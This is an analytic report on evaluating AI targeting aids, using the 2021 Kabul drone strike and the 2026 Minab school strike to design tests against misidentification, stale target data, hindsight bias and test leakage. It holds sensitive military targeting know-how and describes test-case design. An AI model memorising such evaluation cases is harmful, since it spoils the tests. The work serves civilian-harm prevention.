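The military accepted that ten civilians had died at the two headquarters. It rejected the claims about the bakery and the fire station for insufficient evidence, although photographs and videos of casualties had appeared online. Hathaway and Khan discuss Tabqa as a failure to detect civilians, and Islamic State may have been using some of these buildings too. So a tester can be more confident that the files didn't support the claim of exclusive use than that the buildings were purely civilian.

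The best-known precedent is the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government said that planners had located a Yugoslav arms agency incorrectly, and that databases that should have flagged the embassy still listed its old address. China did not accept this explanation. By that account, the attack involved both a wrong location and an outdated record, and correcting either might have prevented it. The age of target data is also an issue in the 2026 strike on the school in Minab.

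### The Kabul strike, cue by cue

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 involved several of these errors, and the military has published enough detail to follow it almost hour by hour. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at the airport during the US evacuation. In a military briefing, General Kenneth McKenzie said that leaders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some agreed with the drone footage, and some conflicted with it.

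The two leads that stood out were a compound believed to be used by planners from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and repeated reports of a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 a.m., as many as six drones were watching the compound when a white Corolla stopped there. Suspicion of the driver began with that stop, and the rest of the case against the driver built on it.

Even after admitting the mistake, McKenzie maintained that the compound was connected to ISIS-K, because attackers launched rockets from it the next day. But a visitor to such a compound isn't necessarily a member of the group. White Corollas are also common in Kabul, so the match with the reports was weak evidence by itself.

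McKenzie said the men from the car received a bag at the compound, while Lewis and colleagues write that the driver handed it over. At 9:05 the car picked up a third man, also carrying a bag. At 9:35 it reached a compound with an office of Nutrition and Education International, a US-funded aid organisation. The driver, Ahmadi, worked for the organisation, but the people following him didn't know that.

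The men unloaded bags and jugs from the car shortly before 11:22. At about the same time, US forces learned from sensitive intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The timing seemed to fit, but many people in a large city are unloading cars at any given moment, and McKenzie mentioned nothing in that intelligence that pointed to this particular car.

After a stop at another office building, the Corolla returned to the aid office at 2:00. Men loaded its boot with items that analysts took for explosives. Hathaway and Khan report that people also read a stop at a Taliban checkpoint and a gate closing behind the car as signs of an attack plot.

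Four men left in the car at 3:47, and the driver dropped off his passengers one by one between 4:11 and 4:39. At 4:51 he pulled into his family's home, about three kilometres from the airport. The car had not been this close to the airport all day, and the team worried that it could reach the boundary within moments. When a man approached the car, the team took him for a co-conspirator. They fired at 4:53 and killed ten civilians, including seven children.

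Even the explosion seemed to prove the team right, because it was much larger than the missile should have produced. The team therefore reported secondary explosions, as the task force near Raqqa had. The most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. In September McKenzie said analysts couldn't rule out a small amount of explosives in the car, but a second investigation concluded in November that the car's contents had posed no risk to US forces.

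Several facts from that day suggested that Ahmadi was not a member of ISIS-K. He spent hours at the aid office. The US Agency for International Development, which sponsored the organisation's sites, knew exactly what they were, but the people choosing the target never received that information. Lewis and colleagues add that he visited a Taliban-controlled police station, an unlikely stop for a member of ISIS-K because the two groups are enemies. He also dropped off three passengers before driving home, which looks a lot like the end of a working day.

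Investigators also found a late warning in the footage about who else was present, as Lambert reports in *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. According to The Washington Times (2021), the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, thought that analysts could easily have missed the child at the time. *Leveraging AI* suggests that an automatic alert about people entering the area might have given decision-makers more time. The alert might have saved the children, but it would not have corrected the belief that Ahmadi was a terrorist. Information about the aid office was more relevant to that belief.

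Said led the November investigation and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of his findings, attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". It reports no violation of the law of war and accepts that those involved sincerely believed they faced an imminent threat. His recommendations included procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission and a review of how forces check for civilians.

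The full report is classified, and the summary doesn't identify which cues people misread or how the bias worked. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises Said for speaking vaguely about checking confirmation bias and for limiting his recommendations to self-defence strikes against imminent threats. The criticism seems fair, since similar reasoning appeared years earlier in Mosul and Raqqa. The Intercept (2021) complained more broadly that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin".

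McKenzie's account suggests at least two ways the bias could have worked, the first of which is through attention. He said that the military tracked many other people that day but nobody as closely as this driver, because drones were limited and the lead seemed good. Analysts watching almost any driver closely for eight hours would see stops, bags and passengers, and these analysts had no similar record of an innocent driver for comparison.

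Bias can also come from the data. US forces tracked suspected threat locations but had no equivalent record of civilian ones. A stop at a suspected safe house therefore added to suspicion, but a stop at a charity could not reduce it. CNA calls this a "threat-centric" way of building a pattern of life. An AI aid using the same location data would have the same bias, even without the human tendency to defend an existing belief.

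McKenzie also stressed that the strike was not rushed, since the team had watched the car for eight hours, but later said there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because watching one man at length on one working day provides many cues but not many separate reasons to suspect him.

### What five weak cues are worth

Suppose that one in every 100 men a drone crew might follow is a threat, and that each of five cues, such as carrying a bag or making a certain kind of stop, appears in 40 percent of threats and 20 percent of other men. These figures are invented. The odds that a man is a threat (the chance that he is, divided by the chance that he isn't) start at 1 to 99. Each cue is twice as common among threats, so seeing it doubles the odds.

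If the cues are independent, five doublings multiply the odds by 32. The odds become 32 to 99, a probability of 32 / (32 + 99), or about 24 percent. Independent here means that among threats, seeing one cue makes the others no more likely, and that the same is true among innocent men.

Now suppose that all five cues arise because the man drives colleagues and supplies around for his job. Anyone with that job carries bags, loads the car and makes several stops. The other four cues therefore add nothing after the first, so the odds double only once, to 2 to 99, and the probability is about 2 percent. An analyst who counts the cues separately would overestimate the probability twelvefold.

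In a population of a million men, 10,000 would be threats. If the cues were independent, about 102 threats and about 317 innocent men would show all five. If the cues always occurred together, 4,000 threats and 198,000 innocent men would show all five.

Even in the independent case, three out of four men who show all five cues are innocent. It would take eleven such cues for the probability to pass 95 percent. Real cues usually fall between the extremes. If the first doubles the odds and each of the other four raises them by only a fifth, the probability reaches about 4 percent.

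A starting probability of 1 percent may be too low for Kabul, because the Corolla had come from a suspected safe house. If the starting probability is 20 percent, five independent cues raise it to 89 percent, but five versions of the same cue raise it only to 33 percent. Most of that 33 percent comes from the first suspicion, so someone should have examined the link between the car and the compound at least as carefully as the bags.

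The same calculation works for evidence of innocence. If innocent men make a particular stop five times as often as threats do, seeing a man make that stop lowers the probability that he is a threat from 24 percent to about 6 percent. Ahmadi's long visit to the aid office might have lowered the estimate in a similar way if anyone following him had known what the building was.

Confirmation bias distorts the calculation when an analyst's existing belief leads them to give a cue too much weight. The belief then counts twice, once in the starting odds and again in the reading of each cue. In Kabul, analysts appear to have gone further and treated contact with the Taliban as grounds for suspicion when it probably should have lowered their suspicion.

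Software can do this arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer. Five database entries may all come from one intercepted call, and a model that treats them as independent will assign high confidence on very little evidence. But an aid that records the source of each report might detect repetition that a tired analyst would miss.

### What to vary in a test

The table lists what a tester could change for each class. Its third column describes possible failures, inferred from how such software works because the five cases document human errors. Whether a reviewer would catch the aid's error or accept it through automation bias is a separate question. For most of these tests, the evaluator should change one item at a time so that the cause of any change in the output is clear.

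| Class and main case | Human failure | Form it could take in an AI aid | What a test should vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperceived object (Ramadi) | Observers took a child for a heavy object | A detector labels a small or half-hidden person as equipment | People's size and posture, viewing angle, image quality, ordinary or infrared video |
| Ordinary behaviour read as hostile (Mosul) | Analysts took men at a gate as a military sign and explained away the lack of weapons | A model gives a high threat score to behaviour that is also common among civilians | Signs of weapons or family life, local customs, neutral or loaded wording in the logs |
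| Belief confirmed by ambiguous evidence (Raqqa) | The task force took a reflected blast as proof of explosives | A summary presents ambiguous evidence as confirmation, or a score counts one fact several times | The initial suspicion, the order of the evidence, the number of reports that repeat one source |
| Information attached to the wrong place (Kunduz) | The crew kept the description and set aside the coordinates | Software matches a report to a similar building nearby, or follows the wrong vehicle after a swap | Whether coordinates and description agree, the number of lookalikes nearby, access to the no-strike list |
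| Outdated file (Tabqa) | Staff approved targets on old reports and an unsupported claim of exclusive use | The aid retrieves an old label and treats it as current | The age of each report, newer imagery that contradicts it, records of earlier civilian use |

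## How the Minab school came to be struck in 2026

An outdated file also led to the US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. In this case the people preparing targets were using Maven, and accounts differ on whether it contributed to the error. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most accounts of the decisions inside the military come from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, but the evidence about the building is much stronger.

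### From naval building to school

The school building was once part of a base of the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence had gone up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field and other play areas appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also describes a 2018 image with playground markings and rows for school assembly. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard, according to a CNN report retold in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026).

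The school also appeared in publicly available text. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. Albergotti also writes that reviewers who didn't compare new images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the military label. That is only partly convincing, because the painted playground was visible without comparing images, although a base can have a sports field too.

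The school still had ties to the Guard. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes it as one of more than 30 schools with the same name, set up for children of families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils had parents at the neighbouring base, and others were local children. A search on the school's name could therefore have shown both that the site was a school, which should have stopped the attack, and that it had a link to the Guard, which a careless analyst or a program might have read as support for the old label.

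### A note outside the target database

One analyst did notice the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The tool was not linked to the official database that staff use to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, and a U.S. Senate (2026) letter from 25 senators repeats the press reports. These accounts may all come from the same few people who know the investigation, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

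The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Los Angeles Times reported that at least two other intelligence databases had never been connected to the official one. A correction made elsewhere could reach the target file only if someone copied it over.

The senators' letter refers to several later reviews of the site that left the database unchanged. In another letter, one of those senators complains that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target (Kaine, 2026). If each reviewer started from the same label and the same evidence, the reviews were barely independent of one another, and a long history of approvals would be no reason to trust the file.

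According to the Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still labeled the school building as military when the agency passed its data to US Central Command, where officers used the data to create coordinates for the strike. Those officers were responsible for checking the data, and intelligence officers are supposed to update older data with new imagery. The Times adds that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea.

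The accounts use "outdated" to describe different things. The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, while Harici, citing CNN, reports that the information on file was more than ten years old. Both can be right if the label was older than the latest image. But if someone did use an image from about 2019, the school was already visible in it. In that case, newer imagery wasn't essential, and the failure was that nobody used the available image to question the label.

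The no-strike list was also a poor safeguard. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon specialist in civilian harm, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date.

### A thousand targets in a day

The decision to strike this building did not have to be rushed. Albergotti's sources say that the Guard complex would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list that the US had compiled over decades and that military lawyers could examine. The senators note that the administration had also spent weeks planning the war.

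The staff were short of time because they had thousands of files to update. Harici, citing CNN, writes that analysts began with moving targets that forces were likely to strike early and with places that immediately threatened US troops. They left fixed sites for later and never got to the one in Minab. This order makes some sense, since a missile launcher's recorded position can be out of date within hours. A building stays in place, but its use can change, so a missile can hit the correct coordinates and still strike the wrong target.

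Bloomberg's investigation found that US forces hit over 1,000 targets during the war's first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, and about three times the daily average for the first 38 days. Maven helped by cutting work on target lists from hours to minutes.

A proper check of the first day's fixed targets would have taken a lot of work but looks possible. Suppose it takes half an hour (an invented figure) to compare a file with a recent image and search for the site in public sources. Checking 1,000 files would then take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. The Times reports that the two main agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. Those analysts had other work, and checking all 13,000 targets of the following weeks would have taken 13 times as long.

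### The approval

The database contained warnings that the intelligence was old. According to Harici's account of CNN's reporting, a senior officer had to approve a target before it could enter a strike list. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

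It isn't clear how many of the other checks took place. The Los Angeles Times described vetting as optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the paper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unknown whether the command started the formal vetting process.

Albergotti describes another check, in which people review each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for this at Minab. It is an awkward procedure because reviewers must suspect a problem before they can use the tool best suited to finding one.

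In The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), Bryant described the checks he would have expected. He said an image and a statement that a place belongs to the enemy are "just the start", and that staff should then seek other intelligence and get as close as possible to a live view of the target and any civilians there. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the Minab site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

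### The strike and the counts of the dead

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Hundreds of pupils were probably inside when the staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. A Minab resident told Amnesty International that the staff began contacting parents at around 10:00, some 15 minutes before the authorities closed schools nationwide. The provincial governor said that the school was hit at 10:45, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). One father had collected his son and driven off about ten minutes before he heard the explosions.

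The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to the Associated Press's analysis of satellite images. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles struck the school. The Associated Press could not verify the number. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but the preliminary US investigation found the United States responsible, and the Times notes that no other country in the war uses Tomahawk missiles.

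The strike on the Minab school was a case of misidentification, rather than a stray missile or a failure to notice civilians near a real target. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school building was itself on a US target list.

The Associated Press reports that Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. Of the adults, 26 worked at the school and five were parents who each lost at least one child there. Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168. The UN mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

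Iranian figures are higher. Iranian officials quoted by the Times put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which the Associated Press reports as the total number of dead and CNN reports as children only, with 14 adults in addition. In a statement from OHCHR (2026), the UN human rights chief used "a reported 168" for pupils and staff together. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from confusion about whom the 168 includes. The count of 157 is the firmest because every victim in it is named, but it is a minimum.

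The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. That legal finding does not explain how the wrong label went uncorrected or what the software did.

### Competing accounts of Maven's part

In March, officials told the Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. They thought it unlikely and attributed the strike to a common kind of human error. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, specifically the thousands who gather intelligence and build target lists.

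Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have studied the images more closely or searched the internet. That may be true of software set up to make those checks, but a system that takes an old label from a database and adds the building to a target list would repeat the mistake faster.

Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, gave Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still listed the school as a Guard facility, Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

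The headline of Erfan's newsletter, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates the findings it reports. Those findings list overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. No account describes Maven as ordering or carrying out the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for "the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that people missed. Erfan thinks these functions repair the gap that investigators had found. They suggest that such a check was technically feasible and that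 Maven in February either lacked it or had a weaker one. They don't prove fault, because a company can improve a product without having been to blame for an accident.

Most of these accounts are compatible. People let the file go out of date, Maven passed the error on, and other people relied on the result. On this reading, Semafor's sources are right about where the error began, and Bloomberg's are right about why it wasn't caught. Palantir's statement could also be accurate. In that case, the gap in checking arose because the company didn't regard finding bad intelligence as its job, while some users assumed the software was doing it.

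It is harder to say whether AI "recommended" the school as a target. Albergotti writes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this was a building on an old list. But Maven might have taken the building from that list and ranked it, which someone could fairly call a recommendation. It is also unclear which component was involved. According to the Times, Claude doesn't directly create targets, although it works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless "suggested" loosely means helping with the list.

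CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts seem to conflict directly. In one, people ignored warnings that were there, while in the other, people expected a warning that never came. The warnings may have appeared in the target database and been lost when the data moved into Maven. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places them in the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which could mean either the database or Maven. Alternatively, senior commanders may have seen the warnings and approved the list, and staff further along may have seen only the approved list. The warnings may also have concerned only the age of the file, when staff were counting on Maven to flag that its contents contradicted newer evidence. The same officer could not have both seen a warning about this building and been misled by the absence of that warning.

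The officials' first statement, that new technology was probably not the cause, is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's finding of overreliance if "cause" includes contributing factors. Bloomberg's account is later and draws on people who worked on the review, which counts in its favour. But all of these sources are anonymous, and the organisations involved have an interest in who gets the blame.

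### What the Pentagon's report could settle

Lawmakers told CNN that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April. A US official said it had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Bloomberg reported on 15 October, according to EconoTimes, that senior officials planned to hold publication until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, and there has been no sign of its release since.

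It could show which system displayed the warnings, what they contained and who dismissed them. It could also show whether Maven imported the record's age along with the label, what its recommendation contained, whether anyone vetted the target and which image anyone last looked at. These details would show which of the possible explanations above is correct.

Even so, the evidence may be incomplete. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence as the third stage of a damage assessment. CNN's sources said the first two stages were complete within a week, but nobody had ordered the third by early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. If the investigators did not do an equally thorough review, there may be no full inventory of the imagery and intelligence the military had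 on the school before the strike. An evaluator needs that inventory to build a test case.

Even a complete report could not show whether a better aid would have prevented the attack, because that requires running the aid on the file.

### Testing the data, the warnings and the response

The label was wrong before Maven used it, so part of the testing has to cover the database alone. An evaluator could draw target files at random and have analysts who cannot see the labels identify each location from recent images, public listings and notes in unconnected tools. The evaluator should count old files and wrong files separately, because a ten-year-old file on a runway may still be accurate. The sample also has to be large. If ten files in 1,000 are wrong, about a third of random samples of 100 files will contain none of them.

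A test of the software's warnings would use several versions of the Minab file, such as with and without the 2019 note, or with images from before and after the fence went up. The aid should flag the school but not a naval building that has an equally old file and hasn't changed. An alert based only on age can't distinguish the two. In another invented example, 600 of 1,000 files are old enough to trigger an age alert, and six of those describe places that are no longer military. Only one alert in 100 would then identify a wrong target, and busy officers would soon start dismissing the alerts. An alert based on contradictory evidence might flag 20 files and find four of the six. One alert in five would be right, though it would miss the other two wrong targets. The evaluator should also check that each warning in the database reaches the screen where someone approves the target.

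Officers need a separate test, because a correct warning achieves nothing if the officer who sees it approves the target anyway. Testing for the failure in CNN's account means giving officers accurate warnings under time pressure and recording how often they stop to verify the target. Testing for the failure in Bloomberg's account means giving them a wrong file with no warning, telling half of them that the software screens for stale intelligence, and comparing how carefully the two groups check. Both tests are necessary because fixing one failure can make the other worse. Checks like those Palantir added may catch more bad files, but they also give reviewers more reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound.

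## Turning past incidents into test cases

The error at Minab was in one file, so a test can start from that file. In most incidents, the error is harder to isolate. To turn one into a test case, an evaluator reconstructs the information people had at some moment before the strike, queries the aid about it, and compares the output with an answer the evaluator can defend. Each step is easy to get wrong, usually because the evaluator already knows the outcome. The 2021 Kabul strike, in which a drone team followed an aid worker's white Corolla for eight hours and killed ten civilians, is a good worked example because much of its timeline is public.

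### Stopping the clock and rebuilding the evidence

Every case needs an information cutoff, a time before the strike after which the aid receives no information. For Kabul it could be 4:52 p.m., when the car had just parked and the missile was a minute away. Testing the same day with cutoffs at 9 a.m., noon and 4:52 p.m. shows whether the aid's confidence rises as stops and bags accumulate, even though one innocent job could explain them all.

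The cutoff applies to when a fact reached someone, which may be long after it became true, if it reached them at all. Just Security, citing CNN and New York Times reporting on Kabul, describes CIA analysts who had signs that children were present but could not get word to the operators in time. The US Agency for International Development likewise knew about the aid office. An evaluator should therefore build two versions of the test case, one with only the information the strike team had and one with everything the government as a whole had. The narrower version tests whether the targeting aid would have reasoned better than the team, and the wider one tests whether it would have found information the team never received. Giving the targeting aid the wider version and comparing it with people who had only the narrower one would overstate its ability.

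The next step is to gather the inputs for the test case. Some of the Kabul material is public, including drone video, as The National Interest's *Pentagon Releases Video of Kabul Air Strike That Killed Ten Civilians* reports. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 redacted pages from an uncompleted Central Command investigation. But the inspector general's full report is classified, and so are the 60 or more intelligence reports that the team received before the strike.

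An outside evaluator has to make stand-ins for the rest, for example by driving a similar car around a similar city, filming it from a similar height and writing invented intelligence reports. In the U.S. Central Command briefing, General Kenneth McKenzie said the real reports typically came from intercepted signals, with some from human sources. The invented reports should have the same mix, and many should contradict each other or have nothing to do with the car. A case containing only the few reports that turned out to matter wouldn't test whether the AI aid can help pick them out, which is the hardest part of the analyst's work.

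The stand-ins also mustn't be better quality than the originals. According to Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, the inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video played a role in the Kabul error. An aid that recognises water containers in a clear new recording might not have recognised them in the video available that afternoon. If an armed force lets a cleared evaluator run the aid on the original material for even a few incidents, the evaluator can compare those scores with the scores on the stand-ins. Without that comparison, it's unclear how far a good score on stand-ins predicts a good score on real files.

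### How answers leak into a case

McKenzie's briefing is the best public timeline of the strike, but copying it into a test case will reveal the answer. He described one stop as a compound "which we now know to include" the aid organisation's office. He called the items in the boot "assessed at the time to be explosives", from which a reader can tell that they weren't. Deleting such phrases is necessary but not enough, because McKenzie also chose the seven points on his map after he knew what had happened.

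One way to check test cases for unintended clues is to remove most of the evidence and ask the question anyway. If the aid still does much better than guessing, something other than the evidence is revealing the answer. It might be the formatting, or the evaluator may have used blurry footage for all the civilians and sharp footage for all the fighters.

Language models pose a further problem because their training data includes accounts of famous strikes. Changing the names does little to disguise a story with a white car, water containers, an aid worker and an airport evacuation. The evaluator can ask the model to name the incident or to continue the story past the case's cutoff. If it can do either, the case is useless for that model. Even a model that fails both checks may have learned the lesson of the incident, so a gap between its scores on famous cases and on similar unpublished ones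 is a better sign of prior exposure.

Some test cases have to stay unpublished. The best candidates are incidents that never made the news and wholly invented ones. Someone other than the developer should hold these cases, run them where the developer can't log the inputs, and replace them from time to time.

An aid that can search today's web will find articles about the strike, but cutting off the web would be unfair, because a search of public sources was one of the checks that could have exposed the error at Minab. An archived copy of the web from before the cutoff, where one exists, solves both problems.

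### How hindsight gets into the labels

A leak gives the aid an unfair advantage, while hindsight leads the people who build the case to think the right answer was more obvious than it was. Medicine has studied this effect of hindsight for longer than armed forces have. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know the outcome overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that once someone in court points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even the jurors can see it, and they struggle to forgive the specialist who didn't.

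A child was visible in the Kabul footage two minutes before the strike, but Sami Said, the inspector general, told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). A viewer had to be looking for a child to notice one, and anyone labelling the clip today will be looking because they already know a child was there.

A breast screening study suggests how much such context can matter. For *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, radiologists re-read images that earlier readers had passed as clear, all from women who turned out to have cancer. They classed 12 percent as showing a clearly visible tumour from the images alone, and 19 percent, or 39 cases, when they also had clinical information. The images were also unusually difficult as a set, which probably made the radiologists more alert than someone on an ordinary shift. The same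 would probably be true of people labelling a set of mistaken strikes.

An evaluator can measure how knowing the outcome affects labels with a design from psychiatry. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors the same case history with different endings: a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident. For Kabul, one group of labellers could read that the driver was a bomber, another that he was an aid worker, and a third could read nothing about the ending. Any consistent difference between the groups' labels would come from the ending, because the evidence is identical. The evaluator should keep the labels from the group that wasn't told the ending.

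### Deciding what the right answer is

The strike team could not have known from the evidence they had at 4:52 p.m. that Ahmadi was an aid worker, but they could have recognised that they hadn't established he was a threat. The test case therefore needs at least three possible answers: the evidence supports the suspicion, the evidence counts against it, or there is not enough evidence. If the only answers were yes and no, a guess of "civilian" would score the same as sound reasoning.

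Even with three answers, informed people disagree about Kabul. Said thought the team's conclusion was "not unreasonable" given what they had. Just Security found it hard to understand how anyone could treat a common car, a laptop bag and some water containers as confirmation. They also disagree about the start of the chain. McKenzie was certain that the first compound belonged to ISIS-K, while Just Security points to later Times reporting that the military still didn't know where the group's building was. An evaluator can't settle that, so it is better to state the reliability of the location report in the case and make two versions, one where it is high and one where it is low.

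Several people, including some who know how civilians in the area live, should label each case independently. Raw agreement between them can mislead because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two people label 100 cases and agree on 80. If each of them labels 80 cases "not enough evidence" and both use the same other label for their remaining 20, they would agree on about 68 cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (80 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.38.

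Cases on which labellers disagree are worth keeping because they are often the ones that resemble a real decision, and a test set without them will make any aid look better than it is. If five labellers split three to two, the evaluator can record the split and penalise the aid only if it reports certainty.

The test set also needs matching cases in which the same kind of suspicion was correct, because otherwise an aid that always advised caution would score best. For Kabul, the match would be the Corolla that the intelligence reports described, but according to Said nobody ever found it. The evaluator has to invent a match or look for a comparable incident in which ground troops later recovered weapons or captured the fighters. A large explosion after a missile hit isn't enough confirmation, since that is what misled people in Kabul and near Raqqa.

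### A family of Kabul cases

Once the evaluator has a base case, they can make variants that change one thing at a time. The table lists nine cases, including the base.

| Version | What changes from the base case | What the aid should do | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing: the strike team's evidence up to 4:52 p.m. | Answer "not enough evidence" | It counts related cues as separate ones |
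| Morning | The cutoff is 9 a.m., after the first stop | Answer "not enough evidence" | One suspicious address is enough for it |
| Different start | The car never visits the suspected compound | Become much less suspicious | Ordinary errands look hostile to it |
| Known office | A location record identifies the aid office | Become less suspicious | It gives no weight to civilian information |
| Clear view | The video shows water going into the containers | Become less suspicious | It keeps to an earlier label |
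| Neutral log | The log has "containers" in place of "explosives" | Become less certain about the cargo only | It treats an analyst's guess as an observation, if its view of the driver swings too |
| Child in the yard | A child is plainly visible before the strike | Raise an alert, with no change in its view of the driver | It confuses who is present with who the target is |
| New disguise | The car and all the reports about it now concern a grey Honda | Answer as in the base case | It recognised the famous story |
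| Real threat | A reliable, independent source ties this car to the plot | Answer that the evidence supports the suspicion | It is cautious about everything |

The grey Honda poses a small problem because Hondas may be rarer in Kabul than Corollas, and a match with a rarer car is stronger evidence. The evaluator can correct for this by stating in both files how common the car is.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the evaluator should run each version many times. If an aid flags the base case in 12 of 20 runs and the known-office version in 11 of 20, it has probably ignored the office. Because all nine versions come from one incident, they show a lot about how an aid responds to particular cues but very little about how often it would be wrong elsewhere.

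### CNA's exercise and four functions to test

In the 2022 CNA paper *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski considered whether AI could have helped in Kabul. They matched the apparent causes of the strike to entries in their own table of AI applications, and supplemented the alert about people entering the area with a possible automatic pause in the attack and a record of civilian locations. They didn't run any software. They called the exercise a validating step for their findings but said much more work was needed.

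Choosing a tool that might have prevented a past incident can produce useful hypotheses, but it validates very little. For example, someone who knows that children were in the yard will naturally choose a tool that detects children. The exercise can't show whether the tool would have detected those particular children, who were half hidden, or how many false alarms it would have raised that day.

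The four functions that CNA recommends as starting points are all specific enough to test:

- An alert for passers-by needs clips in which someone does or doesn't walk into the area. CNA notes that drone operators often zoom in just before firing, so some clips should keep the person outside the narrow view. The evaluator should also record how early the alert comes. Said later mentioned two children visible in Kabul nine seconds before launch, and an alert that late may be no use to anyone.
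- An alert for changes since the damage estimate needs pairs of images, old and new. Some pairs should contain a meaningful change, such as extra vehicles beside a house, and others only different shadows or weather.
- An alert for a swapped vehicle needs tracking footage in which a car passes out of sight and either the same car or a similar one comes out.
- Recognition of protected symbols needs images of red crosses and red crescents, including weathered or torn ones and some in infrared. CNA mentions that Australian forces have tried this function in field experiments and found it useful.

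The alert for passers-by mostly concerns undetected civilians, so a high score on it would be weak evidence that an aid prevents misidentification. The change alert concerns both problems, because a new playground can show that the target has become a school. The swap alert concerns identity, but it would not have gone off in Kabul, because the team had followed the wrong car from the beginning. Confirmation that it was still the same car might even have reassured them that they had the right target.

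### The proposal for emblem tests

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published after the Minab strike in 2026, proposes making symbol recognition a formal requirement. It points out that the Pentagon has no specific rule that targeting algorithms must recognise humanitarian workers. It calls for pass/fail tests that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, regional commanders would also have to certify that testers had checked it against the aid groups and civilian conditions in their area. The International Committee of the Red Cross would convene a group to set standards for the training data.

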